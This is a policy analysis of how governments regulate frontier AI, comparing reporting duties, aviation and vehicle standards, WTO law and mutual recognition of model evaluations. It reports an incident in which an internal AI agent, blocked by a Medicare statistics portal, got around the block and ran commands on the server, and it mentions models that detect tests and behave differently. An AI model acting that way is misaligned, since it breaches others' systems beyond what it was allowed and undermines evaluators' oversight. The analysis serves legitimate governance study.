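Two governments may want to prevent the same harm but choose different legal tools. One can impose duties in advance, such as testing a model before release, while the other can let the company decide what to do and hold it liable afterwards if it was careless. The EU relies mainly on advance duties for frontier models. California requires companies to make public promises and penalises those that break them.

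Australia may combine prior duties with criminal liability. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one that suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company could commit this offence if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Criminal penalties might also apply to "egregious regulatory non-compliance", according to Mayger (2026) in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*.

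The same standard would have a different effect under each method. Suppose a developer runs every test in a future international standard and its agent still breaks into a hospital's computers. In the EU, the authorities would presume that the developer had met its duty to test if the Commission had published a reference to a European version of the standard. In California, a penalty would depend on whether the developer had followed its own framework and reported the incident. Under the Australian offence, the tests would be evidence that the developer had taken reasonable steps, but a court could still convict if the developer had seen the agent try something similar the week before and done nothing.

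A common standard can't make these outcomes the same, but it can still be useful under all three systems. It gives a European company a presumption of conformity, a Californian company a clear promise to make, and an Australian court something to compare a company's conduct with. For this to work, the standard has to specify what the developer must do and record. An instruction to "manage risks appropriately" would be too vague for anyone to judge whether a company had followed it.

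Governments also place the duty to report on different organisations. The EU and California require the model's developer to report, while the British Bill and China's rules on cyber incidents require the operator of the attacked network to do so. If an AI agent attacks a power company, the company can describe the damage, but the developer might be the only one who knows that an AI model caused it. A common form should have a part for each, linked by a shared reference number.

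Rules on what authorities may do with a report are harder to reconcile. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended "limited-use protections", which would stop regulators from penalising a company using information it had been required to hand over. Regulators could still investigate independently, as Piper Alderman explains in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The government's November plan did not mention these protections, though the government has agreed to explore something similar. If Australia protected reports and another country used copies of them as evidence, companies would have good reason to send both countries as little as the law allowed. Members of a standards body could share the technical findings and leave out details that identify the company, but a well-known incident would still be easy to recognise.

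Britain has not yet decided how to regulate frontier AI. The Commons committee wants a regulator that can require independent checks, pause training and prohibit a release. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the result. The government promised much less in October, when it said it would look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The institute could use methods from an international standard under either plan, but the standard would have far more effect if a regulator could use the results to stop a release.

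### Differences of purpose

Governments sometimes disagree about what the rules are for. China's cybersecurity standards committee published a test for generative AI services in 2024 that shows how deep the disagreement can be. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and sample from it, and the model must give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. Other countries could adopt most of this procedure, because sampling, grading and reporting a rate are useful for many kinds of test.

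They could not adopt the answers as easily. The Chinese test covers violations of core socialist values, as well as discrimination and other harms. A model that refused to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 might do well on it, but the refusal would count as a failure on a test of historical accuracy. An international text could describe how to measure refusals and let each country write its own list. Countries would then use the same method with different pass marks, and a company might have to sell different versions of its model.

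National security creates a more direct conflict. Information Age reported that in 2026 a US directive withdrew two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, from all non-Americans on national security grounds. The concern was Mythos's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Australia proposes to require independent evaluation of frontier models. If a US order barred foreigners from a model and Australian law required Australian evaluators to examine it, the developer could not obey both. It would have to keep the model out of Australia or persuade the two governments to agree on an exception for evaluators.

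The Australian committee's final report recorded evidence that foreign export controls can cut off access to models even between close allies. It also suggested that companies training models overseas could meet Australia's requirements through the network of safety institutes. This would require a form of mutual recognition. Australia would not have to test everything itself, but the arrangement would depend on the American institute's willingness to share its findings.

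Copyright is another example. The same committee wants companies that train models in Australia to pay for the Australian work they use. This has little to do with whether a model is dangerous, and a standards body that took up the issue would probably lose members who might agree with it about cyberattacks.

National purposes overlap in places. No government wants criminals to use a model to shut down its hospitals, so a test of that ability could serve China, the EU and Australia equally well, even if they kept their other tests separate.

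### Is the four-fifths rule illegal in Britain?

The American four-fifths rule for hiring involves a mixture of these differences. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees claimed that a standard based on the rule would be illegal in Britain, but that is too strong as a general statement.

The rule and its 80% threshold come from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines also call for agencies to consider sample size and statistical significance, so whether an employer meets the threshold does not determine whether it wins in court.

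Suppose an employer's software accepts 500 of 1,000 men (50%) and 410 of 1,000 women (41%). The women's rate is 82% of the men's, which passes the 80% threshold. But if the software treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Now suppose it accepts 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 60%, which fails, although accepting one more woman would have raised it to 80%.

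Britain's Equality Act 2010 sets no such percentage. A practice can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The employer in the first example could therefore lose a British case despite passing the American test. But the Act doesn't forbid calculating the ratio, and British courts look at similar figures. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a promotion test that ethnic minority candidates had passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates.

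The danger is in how the software uses the result. If it added points to women's scores until their rate reached 80% of the men's, it would treat individual men worse because of their sex. That would normally be direct discrimination in Britain, where employers may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only in limited circumstances, such as when the candidates are equally qualified. The United States also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so the two countries agree on this point more than the interviewee suggested.

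A standard could avoid most of the trouble by requiring developers to report selection rates and sample sizes without stating that 80% is fair. That part of the dispute is about format, but whether unequal results should count against an employer who didn't intend them is a question of purpose, and opinions on it can vary within one country. In April 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring.

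### The agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in mid-2026 shows how these differences work in practice. OpenAI had asked one of its agents to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried to get figures from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

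Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament give the dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
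| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It ran commands on the server, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the government called the effects minor, but Anthony Albanese, the Australian Prime Minister, called the incident unacceptable.

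The email came 83 days after the intrusion, and OpenAI had a record of what had happened for at least 29 of those days. Counting from 12 August, a 24-hour deadline would have expired on 13 August, a 72-hour deadline on 15 August, a five-day deadline on 17 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. The email would have missed all four, but it is less clear whether any of them would have applied.

The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a cyberattack by a model if the breach is serious. OpenAI could argue that reading a few program files on an old statistics portal was not serious. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident requires a result such as serious harm to health or property, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI could also question whether an internal agent counted as a model on the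 European market. A report by 17 August would therefore have been prudent but might not have been compulsory.

California probably would not have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers death or injury from a loss of control, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The agent got around Services Australia's controls, and nobody was hurt. New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force, and its definitions largely follow California's. The White House accord came after the incident and imposes no legal duty.

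The Chinese and British approaches would have required more of Services Australia than of OpenAI. Under China's rules, Services Australia, as the portal's operator, would have had a few hours to report the incident if it was serious enough to qualify. A 24-hour rule like the one in the British Bill, counted from when its staff read the email, would have given it until 12 September. It told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September. But the British Bill doesn't yet cover government services, so an identical portal in London might not have been covered. Neither approach could have helped before September, because the operator did not know about the incident.

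No Australian rule required OpenAI to report the incident as an AI failure. An internal briefing in September said that the breach had no regulatory implications. The November plan would probably have covered the incident, but the government has not yet defined "rapidly". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

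The deadlines in the various laws differ a good deal, but the definitions would have mattered more. Several laws define a reportable event by the harm done, and an agent that gets past a security barrier may do no harm the first time. A common standard could instead define a reportable event by what the model did. It might include any case in which an agent gained access to a computer system after the system had refused it, whether or not the agent took anything valuable. Governments with different laws could all use that definition, since it doesn't require them to agree about rights, speech or liability.

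Companies would object that such a definition covers too much. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. If one run in a million met the definition, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, most of them about trivial events. Serious reports could sit unread, as OpenAI's email did for a day and a half in an inbox for tips from the public. Developers could instead report immediately only when an agent had entered someone else's system, as in the Medicare incident, and send minor cases in a monthly summary.

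Even a good definition would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's record of 12 August. Most of the deadlines begin when a company learns of an incident, which gives a careless company more time than a watchful one. A standard could reduce that advantage by requiring developers to monitor their agents' actions as they happen and review the records within a fixed period. If OpenAI had reviewed the June records within seven days and reported within three more, Services Australia would have heard by 29 June. Kwon said OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training when a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

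After Services Australia's staff read OpenAI's email, another eight days passed before Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it. A list of government contact points, one per country and staffed around the clock, would have let OpenAI inform the right people at the same time as the agency. Countries could join such a list without changing their laws.

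## Getting states to accept a common standard

A government gives up almost nothing by adding a name to a list of emergency contacts, and much more by letting foreign inspectors into its developers' data centres. Several instruments lie between these two, and a government that would never sign a treaty might still agree to one of them.

### What each instrument asks of a state

| Instrument | What the state agrees to do | What it keeps | Existing example |
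|---|---|---|---|
| Reference in procurement | Buy only from suppliers that meet the standard | All its laws, and the freedom to stop | Government purchasing rules |
| Recognition of foreign test results | Accept another country's laboratory report | The decision to allow or refuse the product | OECD system for data on chemicals |
| Recognition of foreign approvals | Let in what another government has approved | A vote on the rules, and a choice of which to apply | UN vehicle agreement of 1958 |
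| Identical rules | Impose the same requirements as everyone else | Its own courts and enforcement | EU regulations |
| Treaty with inspections | Let outsiders check whether it complies | The right to withdraw | Chemical Weapons Convention |

A government can write a standard into its purchasing rules without asking any other government. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, recommends this in *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (2025), partly because it could open markets to smaller firms. The approach works best where the state is a large customer, but a developer could still meet the standard only in the version it sells to the government.

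States go a little further when they recognise one another's test results. Since 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods. A manufacturer tests a pesticide once, and each government then decides whether to allow its sale. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where testing bodies review one another's work and countries may not demand duplicate tests.

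Inspections would require the largest concessions from states. Belfield describes how auditors might send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that responded too late might be busy with an unreported training run. Inspectors could then visit to compare the usage reports with the machines. Scholefield and colleagues also propose auditing developers' security and management, and letting a network of safety institutes pause development. The United States and China would be conceding a lot by agreeing to this. Trager and colleagues point out that inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, so the leading AI powers would have to accept checks that the leading nuclear powers did not.

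The table's order doesn't hold for every state. The United States has been willing to write common vehicle rules with other countries but not to recognise their approvals, even though recognition leaves a country freer to keep its own rules. The reasons lie more in how American law works than in how demanding the rules are.

### Aviation and the declared difference

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards in areas such as pilots' licences, aircraft and airports. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, lets states that disagree with a standard depart from it openly.

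Expert panels draft a standard, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sends it to all its members for comment. The ICAO Council, which the members elect, can then adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect after at least three months unless at least 97 states, a majority of the current members, register disapproval. States don't have to ratify it, so a government that does nothing has accepted it.

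Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that can't comply with a standard, or prefers a different rule, must immediately notify ICAO how its own practice differs. ICAO then tells the other members. *Implementation of Annex 9* (Thaker, 2018), an ICAO official's presentation for governments, calls this "conditional binding force". Some differences reflect deliberate policy rather than a failure to comply. In 2021, for example, the EU prepared a common position on which differences from an aircraft operation standard its members should notify, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)74* (2021).

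Declaring a difference can restrict where a state's aircraft and crews may fly. Under the convention, states must recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum. An aircraft whose certificate records a shortfall needs permission from each country it enters. No differences apply over the high seas, where no state has its own airspace and every aircraft must follow ICAO's rules of the air.

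The system depends on states accurately reporting how they differ from the standards, and many have not known how to. According to a description of an ICAO manual on GlobalSpec, a site that sells standards, audits had found that over 70% of states lacked an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. The figure is undated and probably some years old. A review for the ICAO Assembly found that ICAO's own guidance did not make clear what counted as a difference. ICAO also reports in presentation slides that states lack money and staff and interpret the same text differently.

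ICAO therefore does its own checks, and since 1999 it has audited 187 states to see whether each has the laws, inspectors and procedures to oversee its airlines. A state's score is the percentage of applicable audit questions on which its answer and evidence satisfied the auditors. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* gives an average score of 68.67% for those years, and Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 69% for 2025. After about 25 years of audits, states still fall short on nearly a third of the questions on average.

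Aviation accident investigation scored only 56.05% in 2022–2024. An AI body would depend heavily on incident reports, and aviation has had far longer to learn how to investigate incidents.

The audits are also slow. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audit activities in 2025, with seven others postponed. Even if each had covered a different state, ICAO would need more than nine years at that rate to reach all 187. The official who now helps run the programme sees a need to explore time limits on old results. In 2025, auditors recorded nearly three new findings for each one they closed (2,862 against 985).

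States can improve quickly when they have a reason to. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026 after it corrected many of the weaknesses that auditors had found, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Some of the pressure to improve comes from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards and can restrict their countries' airlines if they don't. After it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

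An AI body could let countries declare differences from the standard, as ICAO does, on matters such as reporting deadlines. A country whose law allowed 72 hours could join a standard that required 24, and everyone would know about the gap. But if a leading developer's home country declared a difference from the rule on testing before release, the standard would have little effect. The founders could forbid differences on a few such rules, as with the rules of the air over the high seas. The body would also have to audit countries far more often than ICAO does, because a report on a country's AI testing could be out of date within a year.

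### Approvals that cross borders

In the 1950s a company might need ten approvals to sell the same headlamp in ten European countries. A UN agreement of 1958 removed most of this duplication. The countries that joined agreed on common rules for vehicle parts, and later for whole systems such as brakes. Once one government has had a sample tested and approved the type, every other country that applies the same rule must accept the approval. The part carries the letter E and a number that identifies the country that approved it.

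The saving comes from mutual recognition, because ten countries could all require the same brightness and still each insist on measuring it themselves. Mutual recognition also gives countries a reason to adopt the rules, since a country's approvals under a rule are accepted abroad only if it applies that rule. Members can choose which rules to apply. Since 2017 a new rule has needed the support of four-fifths of the members present and voting.

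The United States stayed out because it doesn't approve car models for safety before sale. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The government later buys and tests some of them, and can order a recall. American officials therefore had no safety approvals to offer other countries, and accepting foreign ones would have meant treating another government's decision as proof of compliance with American law.

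A second agreement, signed in 1998, avoided this problem by dropping recognition. Its members, including the United States, the EU, Japan and China, write global technical rules by consensus. A member that votes for a rule must put it through its own lawmaking process but doesn't have to adopt it. Members that adopt the rule enforce it in their own ways. Europe requires approval before sale, while the United States relies on the manufacturer's certificate.

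The newer agreement has produced far fewer rules, roughly two dozen compared with more than 160 under the older one. Its rules can also take a long time to become national law. Members agreed on the first, for door locks, in 2004, and the United States put it into its own standard three years later. But they agreed on a rule to protect pedestrians in 2008, and the US road safety agency did not propose an American version until 2024.

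Recognition also has a serious weakness, because one authority's mistake affects every country that relies on it. Under the EU's similar approval system, Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars in Europe with software that reduced pollution only when it detected an emissions test. In 2014 researchers who had driven the cars on American roads found emissions far above the legal limits. The EU has since given the European Commission power to test vehicles already on sale and to fine manufacturers, so a single approval is no longer the last check. AI evaluators also worry that a model might detect a test and behave differently during it.

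The 1998 agreement is the more realistic guide for frontier AI. Neither the EU nor California approves general-purpose models before release, so neither has approvals for others to recognise. They could still agree on a common way to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and each could enforce it under its own law. If enough governments began approving models, they could later recognise each other's approvals.

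### What trade law requires

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules already put some pressure on governments to use international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government writing a mandatory rule for a product must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the rule if that standard exists or is nearly complete. A government that follows the standard for a purpose such as safety also gains some protection, because the WTO presumes that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

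Peru used Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade to challenge a European rule that allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines". A Codex food standard also allowed the name for the Peruvian species if the label identified the kind. In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges sided with Peru. They also held that a standard can count as international even if the body that wrote it did not adopt it by consensus, so a standard that an AI body approved by majority vote might count too.

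A standard written by a small group of states might not qualify as an international standard under WTO rules. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body considered rules for dolphin-safe tuna from an organisation that states could join only by invitation. It decided that the organisation had not been shown to be open to all WTO members, so its rules did not qualify. An AI coalition that wanted the benefit of Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade would have to let any WTO member join on equal terms.

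The article also has wide exceptions. A government can depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security, for example because of climate, geography or a fundamental technological problem. Roberts and Ziosi observe that these exceptions lead countries' rules to diverge in practice. The exceptions would be especially easy to use for AI, because a government could reasonably say that a two-year-old test no longer detects what the latest models can do.

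The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade may not cover AI models, because it deals with goods. It would apply to a robot or a chip, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has no equally strong duty to use international standards.

### When a government calls it security

The main WTO agreements also contain a security exception. The one in the agreement on goods lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns arms or other goods that supply the military, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. A member may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests.

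The United States has long argued that each state alone decides when the national security exception in WTO rules applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia from Ukraine. It held that panels could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. It left Russia mostly free to define its own security interests, as long as it did so in good faith.

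Governments that treat frontier AI as a security matter have a plausible case under this reasoning. The same model may serve a bank and an army, and a government could describe the chips that run it as goods that supply the military. If a model had recently helped foreign hackers attack a power grid, the government could also point to an emergency. It would have more trouble defending a rule that simply favoured its own developers in normal times.

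But a powerful state may face few consequences for losing a case. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium fell under the exception. The United States said it would keep the tariffs and appealed to a court that had lacked enough judges to hear appeals since 2019, which left the rulings without legal effect. Trade law can therefore do little to compel a government to adopt a common AI standard, though it can encourage one that is already willing.

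National AI laws contain similar exceptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that comparable exclusions recur across its sample. The rules that do cover these systems are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. Aviation has had a similar gap since 1944, because the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. The gap may matter more for AI, since the armed forces can use the same model as everyone else.

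### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, much as ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. To be certified, a state would need laws that met the organisation's standards and a regulator able to enforce them. The proposal aims to give a common standard more force without a treaty or international inspectors for every company.

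In their example, the state would have to license three things:

- the development and release of models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations
- the companies that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

Data centres could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company, so the licences would reinforce one another. A country without the experts to monitor its companies could ask the organisation to do it.

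Certified states would then refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export advanced chips to those states. The pressure would resemble that of a Financial Action Task Force listing, except that governments would apply it by law instead of leaving it to wary banks.

The scheme would help states protect secrets. National regulators would examine the companies, and the international body would examine the regulators, so foreign officials would see less of how a developer trains its models. Trager and colleagues concede that some secrets might still leak, because writing good standards requires knowing what the newest models can do.

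They also try to stop members from leaving enforcement to others. Suppose ten member states each buy $10 billion of AI services a year from developers in an uncertified country, and meeting the standard would cost that country $25 billion a year. If three members refuse to buy, the country loses $30 billion a year and should prefer to comply. But refusing costs each of those members $4 billion a year in lost productivity. Every member would like three of the others to bear that cost, and if they all wait, the country loses no sales and has no reason to comply.

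The proposal would make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying despite the restrictions would lose its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. The change in incentives is real, although the numbers used here are invented. A government that wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would have to persuade the other members to change them, instead of quietly doing nothing.

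Trager and colleagues think the proposal would probably survive a challenge at the WTO if its restrictions were effective and followed agreed international standards. A case about shrimp suggests that the outcome would depend on the details of the restrictions. The United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the aim but faulted the way the ban worked, partly because it shut out shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used nets that protected turtles. The judges upheld a more flexible version in 2001. An import ban on AI that ignored what an individual developer had done might fail for the same reason.

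### If a leading AI power stays out

Certification works best against a state that needs the members more than they need it. If the United States declined to join, the members would have to give up most of the leading models. They would gain nothing from refusing to export chips, because American companies design most of the advanced ones. Washington could also retaliate. A government that saw the standard as a threat to its security might stay out even if it lost the whole $100 billion in the example.

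Applying the ban to supply chains would also hurt members. Suppose a German carmaker writes some of its software with an American model. Other members would have to refuse the car, even though Germany had complied fully. AI-written code is already so common that customs officials could not trace it all. Members would probably have to limit the ban to the models themselves and services built directly on them.

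China's absence would cause different problems. If the United States joined, members could deny outsiders access to most advanced chips and many valuable customers. But American controls already limit China's access to chips, so the threat of a cutoff would put less pressure on China than on a country that still had them. Chinese developers also have a huge market at home. Several of them release models as files that anyone can download, and an import ban would do little to stop those files from spreading.

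Trager and colleagues recognise that the departure of a key state could set off a series of exits, and that losing a few important markets might be enough to do so. They suggest starting with a smaller group if necessary. That group could hold its own companies to a common rule, but those companies would bear costs that competitors in the absent country did not. The group would have to hope that those competitors wanted its customers enough to accept the rule.

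Members could improve the scheme by admitting a model from an uncertified state if its developer met the standard and let an approved outside body check. This would answer the complaint in the shrimp case and reward a careful American or Chinese developer whose government had refused to join. OpenAI, which signed the Paris Declaration without its government, might be a candidate. But a company could submit only the models it wanted to export and keep others for internal use. An accident with those could still affect people abroad, and only the home government can require access to them.

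The members could also ask less of the power that has not joined. A government that rejects an international certificate may still be willing to exchange test results, because it would continue to make every decision about its own companies.

### One evaluation, two states

Suppose the safety institute in state A gives a new model 200 cyberattack tasks, and the model completes 56, or 28%. State B will allow the model to be sold if it completes fewer than 30% of them. The developer offers state B the institute's report and asks it not to repeat the test.

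Before a state accepts another state's test results, it first has to trust the laboratory that produced them. The laboratory may be competent and still belong to a government that wants its national champion to succeed. An agreement should therefore say who may test, what training and independence they need, and how often other members will review their work. Putting such an agreement into practice can take longer than diplomats expect. The United States and the European Community agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement did not work in practice until 2017, and the American drug regulator did not finish assessing each EU country's inspectors until 2019.

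Changing the test conditions can change the score, so the agreement has to fix the important settings and require A to report the others. It also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. With 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 28% runs from about 22% to 34%, so the model's true score may well be above B's limit. A could count the result as a pass while B, using the same report, asked for more tasks.

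States can agree on a precise test result and still disagree about whether the model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues relay Righetti's argument that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous in practice. They contrast this with Miotti and Wasil's view that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. If state A follows Righetti and state B follows Miotti and Wasil, B can accept every number in the report and still refuse the model. B could not refuse it if it had agreed to recognise A's approvals rather than just its test results.

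B also needs to know what access A had, because a low score from the public version may only reflect its safeguards. The agreement should set a minimum level of access, such as a version without safeguards and a record of the model's reasoning, and should bar the developer from blocking unfavourable findings. A might still withhold details of an attack method for security reasons, which would leave B with a score but not the evidence behind it. Trager and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a state recommends a standard without giving the technical reasons, and expect such advice to be less persuasive. The agreement could let one or two of B's evaluators read the evidence in A's offices, or allow B to reject the result.

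Finally, B has to be sure that A tested the same model that the developer wants to sell. An approved headlamp stays the same for years, but a developer can retrain a model after the test or connect it to new tools. A could record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. B can't calculate the fingerprint of a model that runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer would have to confirm that it matches, face a penalty if that is false, and allow surprise checks. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the instructions, tools and safeguards around the model, so the agreement should list these separately and specify which changes require a new test.

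B could also run its own check, with a fifth of the work of a full test. For example, it could give the model 40 new tasks of the same kind and reopen the case if the model completes 15 or more. If the true success rate is 50%, because A made a serious mistake or the developer changed the model, this check will catch the problem about 96% of the time. If the true rate is 28%, it will raise a false alarm about 12% of the time. The agreement could give A and B 30 days to investigate an alarm together while B keeps the model off sale.
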